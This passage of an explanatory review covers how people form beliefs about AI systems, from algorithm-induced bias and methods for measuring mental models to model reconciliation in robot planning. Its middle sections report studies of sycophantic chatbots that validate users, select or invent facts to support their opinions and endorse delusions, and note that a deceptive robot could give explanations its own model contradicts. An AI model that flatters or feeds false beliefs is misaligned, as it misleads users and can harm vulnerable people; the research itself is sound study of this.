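In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving right. Working with an algorithm that gave estimates about 25 points too high shifted their estimates by about 2 points. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. Asking people what influenced them would therefore have missed part of the explanation.

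Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for photographs of financial managers, it produced White men 85% of the time. After seeing these images, participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4% before. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead of the images showed no significant change.

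These experiments establish each link in the loop, but not that bias keeps growing over repeated rounds. The researchers trained the face classifier once, on the first group's judgements, and never retrained it on those of the people it had influenced. Those people ended about three quarters of the way to the classifier's bias, as one would expect if they were approaching a fixed target. The experiments did not test whether training on their judgements would produce a still more biased classifier, or whether that classifier would then make people more biased.

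### Agreeable chatbots and false beliefs

Each message a user sends affects a chatbot's next reply without any retraining, which makes the loop much faster. This loop is the suspected mechanism behind what journalists call "AI psychosis", in which long conversations leave people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who, within weeks of talking to a chatbot, believed he was trapped in a false universe. The suspected cause is usually sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user and validate what they think.

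Chandra and colleagues asked whether sycophancy could mislead even a perfect reasoner. Their simulated user is unsure whether a claim is true, starts at 50%, and revises that figure exactly as probability theory requires. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random according to their current belief.
2. The chatbot privately obtains two facts bearing on the claim. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5.
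3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability $\pi$ it is sycophantic and reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random, truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief and the next round begins.

The model separates how the chatbot behaves from how the user thinks it behaves, much as $M^R$ and $M_h^R$ do. At first the user assumes the chatbot is always impartial. Every reported fact then multiplies the odds of one answer by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), so a user who starts with 50% confidence in the falsehood passes 99% once the facts supporting it outnumber those against it by twelve. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of eleven values of $\pi$ from 0 to 1.

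They then tried two remedies. One was a chatbot that could report only true facts. The other was a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out both how often it was and whether the claim was true.

| | User assumes an impartial chatbot | User suspects sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can invent facts | Spirals rise with $\pi$, reaching half of conversations at $\pi = 1$ | Far fewer; still above the impartial baseline for $\pi$ from 0.1 to 0.5 |
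| Chatbot reports only true facts | Fewer, but above the baseline from $\pi = 0.1$ | Above the baseline from $\pi = 0.2$, and more effective than invention |

A chatbot that presents only true facts can still mislead, because it chooses between two of them. When the user voices the false opinion, the fact an impartial chatbot presents supports that opinion 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can present a supporting fact unless both facts support the truth, so it does this 64% of the time ($1 - 0.6^2$). As the user becomes more convinced of the false opinion, they voice it more often and so get this slanted selection more often.

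Suspicion protects users best against a chatbot that flatters constantly, because they easily notice the flattery and learn to discount it. A chatbot that flatters moderately still gives useful information some of the time, so a rational user keeps listening. Selected facts also leave fewer signs of sycophancy than invented claims, which is probably why they worked better on the suspicious user.

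The numbers depend on settings that Chandra and colleagues chose to be plausible, so they should not be taken as forecasts. The paper reports that the overall pattern does not depend strongly on these settings, but a different starting belief or threshold changes how many conversations spiral. It describes the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, which seems right only for people who use what the chatbot tells them. Someone who ignores the chatbot, or who asks a sceptical friend, may be safer than a perfect reasoner whose only source is the chatbot. A follow-up, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), treats the user's belief as a continuously changing quantity subject to random disturbances, but it also has to assume how users revise their beliefs.

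### Tests with real people

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment that supports the model's basic assumption that agreement strengthens whatever a person already leans towards. People who initially leaned towards opposite answers grew further apart in confidence after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, while an ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap or left it about the same. However, a change in confidence after one conversation falls far short of a delusion.

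In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a feedback loop between user and model in ordinary conversations. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models and scored each message for sycophancy. A user's message scored highly if it praised the assistant excessively, agreed without good reason or sought validation. Among the 505 participants with long enough conversations, a more sycophantic message from the model predicted a more sycophantic one from the user on the next turn (a coefficient of 0.057). The user's sycophancy predicted the model's more strongly (0.151).

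Multiplying the two coefficients shows that less than 1% of a rise in the model's sycophancy would return to it through the user. The user and the model did reinforce each other, but in conversations this short and ordinary the effect was much too weak to produce a runaway spiral by itself. About 90% of real users' messages got the lowest possible score.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-4o simulating each participant. The simulated users were more sycophantic than the human participants from their first reply. When their sycophancy increased, the model's decreased on the next turn, the opposite of what happened with human participants. A developer who tested only with simulated users would conclude that sycophancy corrects itself during a conversation.

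*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbot conversations that had gone badly wrong. Nineteen people, many of them from a support group for those who felt chatbots had harmed them, donated logs containing 390,447 messages. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, following methods developed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the people in 15.3% of theirs.

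Mehta and colleagues then fitted a model in which every delusional message leaves an influence that fades:

$$\text{log-odds of a delusional message} = \alpha + \sum_m \beta_m z_m$$

Here $\alpha$ is the speaker's baseline tendency, and the sum covers two influences on that speaker, one from the other party and one from the speaker's own earlier messages. Each delusional message raises the relevant total $z_m$, which then decays with every turn but can build up if the decay is slow. The weight $\beta_m$ sets how strongly each total counts.

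| Influence | Strength ($\beta_m$) | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A version without influence from chatbot to person fitted the logs significantly worse, which is evidence against the view that the chatbots merely echoed beliefs their users would have voiced anyway. The largest accumulated influence, however, was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This influence made the odds of endorsing a delusion at least seven times higher in about a quarter of chatbot messages. Neither the manager example nor the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, where the chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, has a term for it. If Mehta and colleagues are right, making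 a chatbot less agreeable may not end a spiral already under way, because the chatbot also has to stop building on its earlier messages.

Mehta and colleagues can't establish causation from the logs, because they tested whether one party's messages help predict the other's, and a third factor could drive both. For instance, a conversation that stays on one mystical theme for hours might look like lasting influence in every direction. An experiment that manipulated the chatbot to prolong people's delusions could test causation, but it would be unethical. The sample also consists of people who suffered severe episodes, so it is little help in estimating how often conversations go this way. At least ten of the nineteen mostly used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. However, *DelusionEval* (2026), an evaluation based on transcripts from 18 users who reported such spirals, finds that current chatbots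 still show the characteristic behaviours.

### When nobody can list the states

A language model's reply depends on all the preceding text, so a list of its states would have to include every possible conversation. The kind of search used for the altitude controller could not begin. Xu adds that AI systems, unlike earlier machines, may not give the same output each time.

Mehta and colleagues replace the state list with a label for each message and running totals of past influence. Chandra and colleagues use a probability that the chatbot will flatter and a probability for each thing the user might believe. Both models give probabilities for the next step rather than a definite next step, so nobody can use them to rule out a conflict, as an exhaustive search of the altitude controller can. The choice of labels also limits what an analyst can find. Mehta and colleagues labelled endorsements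 of delusions, so their model can't show whether a chatbot's refusals or corrections helped.

The state list remains useful for the software around a language model. For each file in the programmer's folder, an analyst could record whether the settings let the agent read it, whether its contents have gone to the provider, and what the user believes about both. A search would find the combination in which the agent has sent secrets.json and the user thinks it is private. The search would not require a model of how the agent writes code, because the settings alone determine whether that combination is reachable. Estimating how often an agent opens such a file during ordinary work would require records of real sessions.

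Both approaches also need the user's belief as an input, which these researchers rarely measured directly. Heymann and Degani derived it from the manual and display, and Chandra and colleagues derived it from the rules of probability. Mehta and colleagues had only the messages people typed, and caution that their labels describe the content of those messages, which may differ from what the writers believed.

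## What do people believe about the AI systems they use, and how is it measured?

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people say, draw, predict or do. Sanchez and colleagues point out that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is. Most of these assumptions follow from the task participants are given.

| Method | What the person does | What it assumes a mental model is | What it can miss |
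|---|---|---|---|
| Interview or open question | Answers questions about how the system works | Knowledge that people can put into words when asked | Beliefs they have no words for; the question may also prompt them to invent one |
| Thinking aloud | Says what they are thinking while using the system | Whatever is on their mind during the task | Assumptions so settled that they never come to mind |
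| Teaching back | Explains the system as if to a new user | An account coherent enough to teach | Doubts and gaps that they smooth over to tell a clear story |
| Comprehension scale | Rates statements about the system or their own understanding of it | A set of beliefs that the researcher can list in advance | Beliefs that aren't on the list; misplaced confidence |
| Prediction test | Says what the system will do in new cases | The ability to anticipate behaviour | The reason for a prediction, which can be wrong even when the prediction is right |
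| Drawing | Sketches the system and its surroundings | Parts and the connections between them | Rules and conditions, which are hard to draw |
| Card sorting | Sorts features or examples into groups | A set of categories | What causes what |

Interviews are flexible. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explainable AI, describes combining them with questions about what people are thinking as they do another task. But interviews work best with people who can describe what they believe. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study of how people get news and information, chatbot users lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and produce language. People without that vocabulary may still have sensible expectations of a chatbot.

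People's accounts of their own behaviour are also unreliable. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% used it when doing the task. More than 21% used AI to work out what day it will be two days after a Monday. A programmer's claim that they would never give an agent access to a key calls for similar caution.

One remedy is to study what people do. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that records of how people play a game with an AI can reveal their mental models in ways their conscious answers don't. But behaviour is ambiguous too. A programmer who leaves a live key in a project folder might trust .gitignore, or might never have thought about the agent at all.

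Another remedy is to follow an open method with a closed one. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* first had people think aloud while playing a word-guessing game with an AI, which showed what kinds of belief they formed. A larger group then played online and answered a survey about the AI's abilities. Players who estimated those abilities more accurately also won more often. This may be because understanding the AI helped them win, because winning taught them about the AI, or both.

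### Three measurements of one belief

Suppose a researcher interviews the programmer who wrongly believes that .gitignore keeps a coding agent away from secrets.json. When the researcher asks what the agent can see, the programmer states this belief clearly, saying "everything except what Git ignores".

If the programmer instead thinks aloud while asking for the weather program, they may talk about forecasts and error messages but never mention secrets.json, in which case the transcript would contain no belief about the file.

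In a prediction test, the researcher describes the request and asks whether the agent will open secrets.json. The programmer now has to think about where the program will get its key and may well answer yes, which the test would record as a correct belief.

All three results could be accurate, because people can hold a general rule and fail to apply it when a particular case draws their attention elsewhere. To explain the leak, we need to know which belief guided the programmer when they left the key in the folder, and none of these methods measures that directly.

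People can also predict what an AI system will do while holding a false belief about it. The Cursor user who thought the agent saw only the names of secrets, with the values masked, could have predicted correctly that the agent would open the file and still have been wrong about what the provider received.

More carefully chosen cases can distinguish beliefs that a single question does not. Suppose one user thinks .gitignore blocks the agent from opening the files it lists, and another thinks the agent avoids anything that looks secret. The researcher asks both users whether the agent can open each of four files.

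| File | User who trusts .gitignore | User who thinks the agent avoids secrets | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key file, listed in .gitignore | Cannot open | Cannot open | Can open |
| Harmless log, listed | Cannot open | Can open | Can open |
| Key file, not listed | Can open | Cannot open | Can open |
| Ordinary code, not listed | Can open | Can open | Can open |

Only the log and the unlisted key distinguish the two users. The difference matters because telling the second user that .gitignore doesn't block the agent wouldn't correct their mistake.

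### What researchers have counted as a mental model

Researchers often choose a method for reasons that have little to do with these distinctions. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. For each study, it records how the researchers defined and elicited mental models, what type of mental model their method presupposed, and what type of AI system was involved.

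Some studies evaluated what people understood about a specific system, while others probed beliefs about a whole class of systems, such as chatbots. The traditional distinction between functional beliefs (how a system behaves) and structural beliefs (how it works inside) didn't cover everything the studies looked for, because some also treated analogies, or comparisons of the AI to a person, as part of the mental model. Researchers chose methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of mental models, especially in work on explainable AI and self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles. If studies of cars and chatbots reach different conclusions about users, the methods may be part of the reason.

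According to the review's nine guidelines, researchers should choose methods more deliberately and reflect on what those methods assume, so that others can understand and compare the results. Researchers studying the .gitignore belief, for instance, would need to decide whether the study covers one agent or coding agents in general, and whether users only have to predict which files the agent opens or also explain why.

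The review also bears on a dispute about whether mental models are distinct from folk theories and sensemaking. In principle, the three are easy to separate. A folk theory is an informal, often widely shared explanation of how some kind of thing works, such as "AI companies keep everything you type." The belief that this agent can't open listed files belongs to a mental model. Sensemaking is the process of working out what is going on, as when a programmer discovers the leak and tries to reconstruct it.

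Studies rarely separate the three neatly, since one interview answer can be evidence of all of them. Studies of beliefs about a whole class of systems often find lay theories, whatever the researchers call them. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) also blurs the boundary between mental models and sensemaking, because it defines a mental model as a person's hypothesis about how an event came about, which the person revises whenever a new observation contradicts it. The paper considers an explanation successful when further observations don't contradict the resulting model. By this standard, the programmer's belief about .gitignore would last a long time, because a working weather program doesn't contradict it.

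Sanchez and colleagues object to using the terms interchangeably but don't settle what makes a mental model distinctive. When explaining an interaction, it is useful to check whether a belief implies a prediction about a particular case. If it does, an analyst can write it as part of $M_h^R$ and compare it with $M^R$. Vaguer beliefs still matter, because someone who distrusts AI companies might move the key without having any view about .gitignore.

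### Beliefs about chatbots and agents

People often understand a new system by comparing it to one they already know. In *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, Brachman, Kunde and colleagues (2025) had 24 people do four information-seeking tasks with Gent, an agentic chatbot (one that chooses and carries out its own steps). Participants could see Gent's actions, stated reasons and sources, but they mostly thought of it as something like a search engine and often lacked insight into the language model and software that determined its actions.

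*Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a blog post about the study, reports that 17 of the 24 participants, who worked for a large technology company, talked about search, and nine mentioned concepts such as language models. Participants were highly confident in some incorrect answers. Sixteen wanted more detail about how the system worked, but only 11 of them opened the details available.

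Gent did search for information, so the comparison was partly right. But a language model writes the answer and can get it wrong, so the comparison is misleading when a user assumes that the answer must match the sources beside it. Technology workers probably know more about language models than the public does.

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) elicited beliefs by asking 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two briefs for the same long project. One was for a human colleague and the other was for an AI system that would work on its own for hours or days. The participants gave the human a general direction, like a compass, but gave the AI detailed instructions, like railway tracks.

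Participants generally thought that an AI would follow an instruction literally and miss its purpose. They also gave an AI far more background material than they gave a colleague, because they didn't worry about wasting its time. One participant's brief for the AI contained everything in the brief for a human, plus instructions to report at least once a day on what it had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next, and to ask for help whenever it was uncertain. Without these instructions, the participant expected an AI to "just steamroll right ahead".

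Each person writes both briefs and is compared with themselves, so a naturally wordy writer isn't mistaken for someone who distrusts AI. But Petridis and colleagues did not run the briefs, so the study can't show whether the extra instructions were necessary. Some may have come from habit, since people have learned to write that way from years of giving chatbots short commands.

Rating scales allow much larger studies. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired, using seven-point scales. Those who saw the companion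 video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos affected trust and general feelings about language models but not beliefs about their mental capacities.

A follow-up with 604 people found the same effect on ratings, and people who saw the machine video were also less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. But a high rating for "remembering things" is hard to interpret, because one person may mean human-like memory and another may mean that the chatbot stores earlier messages. Only the second belief would help someone predict what happens to a password they type into a chat.

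### From one answer to the next

People usually see only a tiny sample of what a language model can do and must guess the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalisation function. They write $b(x \mid f)$ for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly, and $b(x \mid x', f)$ for the same belief after seeing its answer to another question $x'$. The change is

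$$\Delta(x \mid x', f) = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f)$$

This matters because people choose which questions to give a model. If $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of a person's questions that are $x$, and $t(x, f(x))$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's accuracy in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

A more capable model can be less accurate in use if people overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, but assumes the second can do all mathematics and gives it all three types of question. With ten questions of each type, the first model gets 10 out of 10 right and the second gets 20 out of 30. The second still solves more problems, so the user is worse off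 only if the harm from ten wrong answers outweighs the benefit of ten more right ones.

To measure how people generalise, the researchers ran an online survey using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in standard tests of language models, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw a model's answer to another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, the estimate didn't change, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were likely to change it, and showed respondents more of those. The survey produced 18,972 examples.

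Whether people revised their estimates was fairly predictable. Given two pairs of questions, one where the estimate changed and one where it didn't, the trained BERT model picked out the pair with the change about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. The BERT model predicted an average 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Failing an easy question lowered people's estimates of a model more than passing it raised them.

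Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions to stand in for people's beliefs about eight language models. Their score for each question is

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the person's belief that it will. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and $\alpha$ sets how much more the wrong ones matter. It corresponds to a person who uses the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha = 1$ means a threshold of 50% and $\alpha = 99$ a threshold of 99%. The researchers rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1.

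| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes counted little and worst when they counted most, possibly because a stronger model shows people more correct answers, which also makes them more confident about the questions it will get wrong. But the difference at the 99% threshold is tiny. The score there depends so heavily on wrong answers that it is close to people's average doubt about questions the model failed, which was 0.39 for the best model and 0.38 for the worst. The researchers estimated it from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance may account for some of the gap. The survey is better evidence that people generalise consistently than that stronger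 models are riskier to use.

Changed beliefs don't always change behaviour. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the use of an AI tool after seeing it make errors on either easy or hard tasks. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to discourage people more from using the tool. They found some evidence that the type of error affected how well people expected the tool to perform, but no significant overall effect on how much people relied on it.

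### Knowing when an answer is wrong

A user also needs to judge whether a particular answer is right. A language model tends to assign a lower probability to its chosen answer when that answer is wrong, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the information in these probabilities reaches users.

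The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' default explanations.

The study used two measures to compare people's confidence with the model's. Calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. If someone gives each answer in a group a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are right, the error for that group is 30 percentage points. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

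| Model and questions | Discrimination by the model's own confidence | Discrimination by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People's calibration error was also much larger than the models', mainly because people were overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, and people used to easier questions might reasonably have expected better. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap as easily, because people and models judged the same answers.

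In a second experiment, the other 179 participants saw explanations of different lengths that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People adjusted their confidence to match the wording. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then selected the ratings from cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Both gaps were smaller in this subset. This is a simulation of the remedy, because they did not run a new experiment in which a model always matched its wording to its confidence.

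Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their answers were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. A user who could consult an expert or a reference book might have benefited more.

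### Why beliefs need measuring again

Both studies tested models that are now old, with participants who had less experience of AI than people have now. Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalise differently as they understand language models better, and recommend collecting new examples over time. Experience may already matter in the study of easy and hard errors, where the effect of task difficulty appeared mainly among people who rarely read or watch material about AI.

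Measuring a belief can also change it. A programmer asked to predict whether a coding agent will open secrets.json may check, and someone asked to teach the system to another person may notice a gap in their understanding. Repeating the test on the same people would partly measure the effects of the first test. Testing a different group each time avoids this but can't show how any one person's beliefs developed.

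The system can also change while the belief stays the same, as some Cursor users found after an update. The professionals who laid down railway tracks drew on past experience with agents, and their caution may have suited those agents better than newer ones. A researcher therefore needs to record the system's version and settings along with the belief, and compare $M_h^R$ with $M^R$ from the same date. A programmer's beliefs in March help explain a leak that month more than what they say in a June interview, after they have learned what the agent can open.

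## How can a system explain itself by correcting a person's beliefs about it?

Model reconciliation is a method for choosing which of a person's beliefs about a system to correct so that a particular decision makes sense. The person may also be wrong about the system in many ways that don't affect that decision. For example, the programmer who trusted .gitignore may also have been wrong about how the agent searches a project or stores its notes, but neither mistake would have led to the key reaching the provider.

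In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) developed the method for automated planning. Earlier planning systems had explained their plans in terms of their own models, which the paper calls a "soliloquy". Such an explanation suits an engineer who knows the system's model and is looking for a fault in it, but it is much less useful to someone who judges the plan by a different model, because it leaves out the differences that make the plan look odd.

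### A good plan that looks like a bad one

The planning models introduced earlier contain facts, a starting state, a goal, and actions with preconditions, effects and costs. A plan $\pi$ is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

The cost of a plan in a model $M$, written $C(\pi, M)$, is the total cost of its actions, or infinity if the plan would not work in that model. A plan is optimal if no other plan costs less, and $C^*_M$ is the cost of an optimal plan in $M$. The need for an explanation arises when the robot's plan is optimal in its own model but not in the person's model of it:

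$$C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi, M_h^R) > C^*_{M_h^R}$$

The person can then think of a plan that seems better and may ask why the robot did not choose it. An explanation is a set of corrections, $\mathcal{E}$, that makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's updated model as well:

$$C(\pi, M_h^R + \mathcal{E}) = C^*_{M_h^R + \mathcal{E}}$$

Sreedharan and colleagues use this definition in their book. The 2017 paper has a looser one, in which a set of corrections only has to make the robot's plan seem closer to optimal to the person.

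The robot keeps the same plan throughout, although it could instead choose one that the person already expects. Every correction must also agree with the robot's own model, $M^R$. The robot can add a fact that the person's model lacks or remove a false one, but it can't invent anything. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, a robot could deceive the person with explanations that its own model contradicts.

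In the programmer's case, a plan that includes opening secrets.json has infinite cost in $M_h^R$ until a correction removes the false precondition.

### A robot that has to tuck in its arm

The standard example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm and a torso that it can raise and lower. Before moving, it must tuck in its arm and lower its torso ("crouch"), or it may topple over. A person steering it might not know this.

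Suppose the robot has to carry a block to another location, and every action costs 1. Its optimal plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put down the block. It doesn't need a separate step for crouching, because tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The person expects only three steps: pick up, move and put down. Their model lacks three facts:

- moving requires a tucked arm
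- moving requires a crouch
- tucking the arm includes a crouch

With three possible corrections, there are eight combinations that the person might receive. The table gives the result of each.

| What the person learns | Steps in the shortest plan they can think of | How the robot's four-step plan looks to them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | One step too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 | **Optimal** |
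| Moving requires a crouch | 4 | Would not work |
| Tucking includes a crouch | 3 | One step too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a crouch | 5 | Would not work |
| Moving requires a tucked arm; tucking includes a crouch | 4 | **Optimal** |
| Moving requires a crouch; tucking includes a crouch | 4 | **Optimal** |
| All three facts | 4 | **Optimal** |

For now, one correction is enough for the person to make sense of the robot's plan. Once they learn that the robot can move only with its arm tucked, they can no longer think of a plan with fewer than four steps.

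That explanation can fail later. Suppose the person reads in the manual that the robot must also crouch before moving. They still don't know that tucking includes a crouch, so they expect five steps, and the robot seems to have skipped one. The plan no longer makes sense to them, even though everything they have learned is true.

Chakraborti and colleagues therefore give a second explanation with two corrections, that moving requires a crouch and that tucking the arm includes one. The robot's plan remains optimal if the person later learns the third fact. The table shows that the explanation is equally safe if the first correction is instead that moving requires a tucked arm. Both versions include the fact that tucking includes a crouch, which the person didn't know when they expected five steps.

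However, someone who has received only the paper's two corrections doesn't know that the arm must be tucked, so they would think the robot could just crouch and move. That plan also has four steps, so they would accept the robot's plan as equally good. But if they were steering the robot themselves, they might drive it with its arm out. An explanation can fully justify a plan and still leave a dangerous mistake uncorrected, because the definition requires only that this plan be optimal.

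### Four requirements and four kinds of explanation

The Fetch example shows why a single standard for explanations is not enough. Chakraborti and colleagues set out four requirements:

- **Completeness:** after the corrections, the person can't think of a better plan.
- **Conciseness:** there are few corrections, since a long list is harder to take in.
- **Monotonicity:** the explanation stays complete whatever else the person learns about the robot's model.
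- **Computability:** the system can work out the explanation easily.

These requirements conflict, so the paper defines four kinds of explanation that meet them to different degrees.

A *plan patch explanation* corrects everything the person has wrong about the actions in the robot's plan. It is easy to compute but can miss the reason the person prefers another plan. Suppose the person also believed that Fetch could push the block to its destination in one step, which it can't. Pushing isn't part of the robot's plan, so a plan patch would not correct this belief, and the person would still think they had a better plan.

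A *model patch explanation* gives every difference between the two models. It is complete, so nothing the person learns later can undermine it, but it may be very long.

A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the person's model. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest set that also keeps the plan optimal as the person learns more.

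| Explanation | Complete? | Concise? | Monotonic? | Easy to compute? | Corrections for Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Model patch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Minimally complete | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the problem | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the problem | 2 |

These ratings are general, and Fetch is an exception to some of them. All three of the person's mistakes concern moving or tucking, which are both in the plan, so the plan patch contains the full difference. This makes it complete here, but no shorter than the model patch.

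Several minimal explanations may have the same size, as with the two pairs for Fetch. They are equally good under the theory, but people may prefer one to another. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) describes an earlier study by the same researchers in which people seemed to prefer corrections about what an action does. For Fetch, people might therefore prefer being told that tucking lowers the torso to being told what moving requires, although only the second fact would be enough on its own.

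### Searching through possible models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the system searches through versions of the person's model. It first turns each model into a list of statements, such as "moving has the precondition *arm tucked*". Every difference between the robot and the person is then a statement that appears on only one of the two lists. The search has four steps:

1. Start with the person's model as it is.
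2. Find the cheapest plan in that model and compare its cost with that of the robot's plan.
3. If the robot's plan is equally cheap, stop. The corrections made so far are the explanation.
4. Otherwise, create new versions of the model, each with one more correction, and return to step 2, always testing versions with fewer corrections first.

For Fetch, the search first tests the uncorrected model, in which the robot's plan is one step too long. It then tests models with one correction and stops at the one in which moving requires a tucked arm. Because the search tries smaller sets of corrections first, it can't miss a shorter explanation.

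The search can save time by first trying corrections to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan that currently looks best to the person. A correction that affects neither plan can't change which of the two looks better to the person.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts with the robot's model, in which the plan is optimal, and adds the person's mistakes back to find the largest set that the person could keep without the plan ever looking wrong, even if they later corrected some of them. The explanation corrects all the other mistakes.

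With Fetch, the system could leave the person unaware that moving requires a tucked arm, or unaware that moving requires a crouch. But if the person didn't know that tucking includes a crouch, the plan would seem unworkable, so the search can skip every larger set of uncorrected mistakes that contains this one. In BlocksWorld, a standard test problem about stacking blocks, this shortcut reduced the number of models to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

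Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on four problems in each of three standard planning domains. They created the person's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model.

| Domain | All differences | Plan patch | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 4–8 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Rover | 10 | 9–10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Logistics | 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

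In BlocksWorld and Rover, the minimal explanations were much shorter than the full list of differences. In Logistics, nearly every difference mattered to the plan, so there was little to leave out.

The searches could be slow. For one BlocksWorld problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. Step 2 takes most of the computation because the system has to solve a new planning problem for every version of the model. A faster method replaces that step with simpler checks, such as whether the plan the person expected has stopped working, but it can't guarantee a complete explanation. For two Logistics problems, it produced three corrections when a complete explanation needed five.

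Random deletions also imitate human error poorly. They simulate people who know too little about what an action requires or does, but never people who believe in a requirement that doesn't exist, as the programmer did with .gitignore. The method can correct such a mistake, but these tests don't show how long the explanations would be for the mistakes people really make.

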